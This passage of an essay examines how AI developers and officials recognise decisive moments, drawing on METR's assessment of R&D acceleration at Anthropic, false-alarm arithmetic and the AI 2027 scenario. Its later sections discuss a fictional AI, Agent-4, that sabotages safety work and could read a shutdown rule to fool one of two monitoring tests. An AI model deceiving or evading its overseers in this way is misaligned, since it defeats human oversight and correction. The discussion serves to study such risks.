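In May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected that Anthropic had relied on weak evidence from a staff survey and had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold and invited METR to check. METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic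 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

They found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). After considering other evidence, they estimated a factor of about two, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

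Anthropic, the company with the best data, had therefore needed outsiders to check whether it had crossed its own threshold, and the check did not settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence as having "multiple plausible interpretations". The philosopher Toby Ord offered one, that part of the speed-up was the one-off jump in ability that a much larger training run usually brings. Anthropic's model Mythos came from such a run, and he calculated that without the jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had not based its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which were just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted. Readers cannot judge that reply, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

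In fairness to Anthropic, the acceleration was hard to recognise at the time, because a change in the rate of progress can be measured only after enough progress has occurred. Two of the models that made the trend clearer finished training only after METR had begun its work. Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step and that the underlying pace had not changed. In April, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, also could not tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous months was real or a statistical artefact.

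Soon after METR's report, Anthropic addressed the threshold in a filing for its share sale. Rodriguez understood the filing to mean that the company had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reported that the company might soon cross it and had not yet found any current model to be over it. In the same filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always identified a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. Companies list every conceivable risk in such documents, so this acknowledgement is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the dates.

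Measurement helps, since Anthropic and METR were at least arguing about a number defined beforehand. But Anthropic's filing, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, also warned that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

OpenBrain's committee has to judge an AI's motives, which is harder still. OpenBrain's probes produce false positives, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that, for all the company knows, every warning is false. Agent-4 is also trying to look trustworthy, a difficulty ChatGPT's makers did not face when they misjudged their product.

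### Selected cases, written thresholds and known stakes

The known cases of misjudgement are famous partly because they surprised people, which weakens the case for "often" in the first step. But the argument requires only a substantial chance that recognition comes too late, and even the 60% in the calculation above would allow participants to succeed more often than they fail. The State Department's cables, which nobody selected for being surprising, are some evidence of such a chance.

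Written thresholds are a better reason for optimism. OpenAI restricted work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out a dangerous level of skill. Anthropic's experience suggests that how a company treats doubt matters as much as the threshold itself. In August it said it did not believe it had reached a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR got 1.97 when it ran the company's private numbers, which is still less than two. If Anthropic had promised to act unless it could rule out a factor of two, an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have obliged it to act. Such a rule might even have applied in May, six months before the November report, when METR found the company's reassurances inadequate. Acting on doubt does, however, lead to more false alarms.

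Some agreements don't depend on anyone recognizing a turning point. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI once let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. According to *Why there is no AGI*, in the newsletter natlikethat, the companies replaced that clause in April with a fixed date in 2032. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but the date stays the same whatever happens before then.

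People can also know that the stakes are high without knowing when the decisive moment will come. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing in September that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI. He did not need to name a date after which it would be too late, and he didn't, because a slower pace, better security and constant monitoring are useful whenever the decisive moment comes. This is probably the most damaging objection to the argument, because it shows that people can make deliberate choices without waiting for a branch point.

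However, a committee can know that the period is dangerous without knowing whether this week's anomaly is the one to act on, so a scenario in which everything depends on one vote is still hard to defend. Knowing about the danger also leaves room for disagreement about policy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it. Anthropic itself released two new versions of its models on 9 November, a day before it set a price range for its shares. Neither step contradicts Amodei's proposal, but a general belief that the stakes are high evidently settles little about what to do in a given week.

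The argument is weakest against exercises. A facilitator who tells players that the moment is decisive may only want them to practise the decision, as a flight instructor announces an engine failure so that the pupil can practise landing. That is sensible, but it would be a mistake to treat the number of teams that chose caution as a forecast.

### What a delay costs

How much late recognition matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the length of task AI can do, measured by how long the task takes people, doubles every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed this rate. Four months is about 122 days, so during a delay of *d* days the length grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/122). The table also gives the result for a slower and a faster rate.

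| Delay in recognition | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | × 1.02 | × 1.04 | × 1.08 |
| 32 days | × 1.10 | × 1.20 | × 1.44 |
| 180 days | × 1.7 | × 2.8 | × 7.8 |

At the four-month doubling rate, an AI that could do a 40-hour task when the warning sign appeared could do a task of about 42 hours after one week, 48 hours after 32 days (the longest time investors took to react to V3), and about 111 hours after 180 days. By then, officials who relied on the original tests would be discussing a much weaker system than the one in use.

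Whether a delay is fatal depends on how much time the characters have. *AI 2027* sets the vote in October 2027, and in the ending where the race continues, the narrator puts the last realistic chance of control in December. If the researchers had noticed the deception 7 or 32 days later, the committee could still have met before the end of the year. A delay of 180 days would have moved the vote to April 2028. A lag like the investors' would therefore have left the characters time to act, but one like the American embassy's in Iran would not.

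The four-month rate is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter tasks in real work, and that OpenAI's figures grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because a computer has to be able to score them, and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people doing them. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on those that required judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

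Even a scenario writer who trusts the chart should notice that a single measurement is imprecise. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. A committee with only this measurement of its newest model could not have told whether the model was on trend or half a year ahead of it.

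### What earlier false alarms do to a true one

Rules that tell people to act when in doubt will produce false alarms, and these affect how people respond to correct ones. As a second illustration, suppose 100 events look potentially decisive and two of them actually are. The people responsible flag 80% of the decisive events and 10% of the rest. On average they raise 1.6 correct alarms (0.8 × 2) and 9.8 false ones (0.1 × 98), so about 14% of their alarms are correct.

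On average, about five of the false alarms will come before any given true one. An official might therefore have seen five alarms, all false, when the true one arrives. She could estimate the chance that it is right with Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb that adds one to the number of correct alarms so far and divides the result by the number of all alarms so far plus two. Her estimate would have been 1/2 before the first alarm and would now be 1/7, which is also about 14%.

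She should respond if that chance, multiplied by the harm a response would prevent, exceeds the harm the response would cause. Suppose the only response available is a long pause that would cause a fifth as much harm as it could prevent. She would order it for the first three alarms, have no preference at the fourth and ignore the fifth. She would also ignore the sixth, which is the true alarm. This would be the correct policy rather than carelessness, since the sixth alarm has only a 14% chance of being right. If she could choose a response that would cause only a twentieth as much harm as it could prevent, she would still use it for the sixth alarm, and would go on using it even if all ten false alarms came first.

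A second, independent test of equal accuracy would also help if people ordered the expensive pause only when both tests gave an alarm.

| Rule for an alarm | Decisive events flagged, out of 2 | Other events flagged, out of 98 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% |
| Two independent tests agree | 1.28 | 0.98 | 57% |

Requiring a second test to confirm the alarm quadruples the share of alarms that are correct, but it also raises the chance of missing a decisive event from 20% to 36%, and the second test takes time. It therefore makes sense to take a minor, reversible step after one alarm and a major one after two. The calculation assumes that the tests fail independently, but an AI trying to deceive its makers might evade both for the same reason.

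Real people may lose trust faster or more slowly than this official does. A poor record need not destroy trust. Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* reprints a passage in which Yudkowsky could not recall a fire alarm that had meant a real fire, yet he kept leaving buildings when alarms went off. But walking outside is easy, while stopping work on a company's most valuable system is far more expensive, and its rivals might not stop.

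### What a scenario writer should specify

A believable branch point needs more than a choice between two options. The writer should be able to answer five questions about it:

- What is the signal? Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, makes a similar demand in *The term AGI is almost useless*. She advises anyone who predicts a sudden change to name the milestone that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research, and to explain why. For a scenario, the writer also has to say what the characters would see on a screen or in a memo.
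- Who receives it, and can they keep it to themselves? METR saw evidence at Anthropic that the public could not. The AI Futures Project's team has also considered a case in which the head of an AI company takes power, in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025). In such a story, the person who learns most may have a reason to tell nobody.
- What is the rival reading? It should be one that a competent person could hold, like Ord's explanation of the jump in Anthropic's scores. If only fools disagree, the writer has made recognition too easy.
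- How long does recognition take for each group? The writer should state the delay in days and compare it with the time left to act. It is also worth trying a delay several times longer, to see whether the plot still works.
- What can people decide before anyone is sure? This includes rules they agreed beforehand, cheap steps they can reverse, and the routine decisions that will stand if nobody objects.

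Kokotajlo and colleagues answer the first three questions well, and their story partly answers the last. In August 2027, officials and OpenBrain still think an AI is unlikely to go rogue, but they agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres "where anything suspicious is detected". In September the researchers detect something very suspicious, but nobody mentions the system in the meetings that follow, and the safety team has to argue for a pause from scratch.

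Their branch point could be rewritten around that agreement, with invented details:

In August, OpenBrain and the government add a rule to the shutdown system. If two different kinds of test suggest sabotage, the company will bar Agent-4 from working on its successor for 14 days, starting the next morning and without a vote. In early September, four safety researchers find that adding noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks. They put this down to chance, because small changes often improve an AI's scores for no obvious reason. The probes raise warnings the same week, but those go to another team, which has investigated five such warnings since spring and found nothing. A researcher who has moved between the teams connects the two results 32 days later. Hardly anyone she shows them to thinks sabotage is more likely than not, and the chief executive points out that DeepCent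 is two months behind. But two kinds of test now suggest sabotage, so Agent-4 loses access to the successor's design the next morning. The committee meets ten days later with new test results and still disagrees about what they mean. In the other branch, the August agreement never defines "anything suspicious". Each team decides that its own result does not qualify, Agent-4 finishes the design, and the committee never meets.

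In this version, the stories diverge because of the wording of a rule that few people thought important when they wrote it. If work on the successor is what keeps OpenBrain ahead, the 14 days use up about a quarter of its two-month lead, which is less than an open-ended pause would. The writer would also need to deal with a weakness in the rule. Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, so it could probably read the rule and would then need to fool only one of the two tests.
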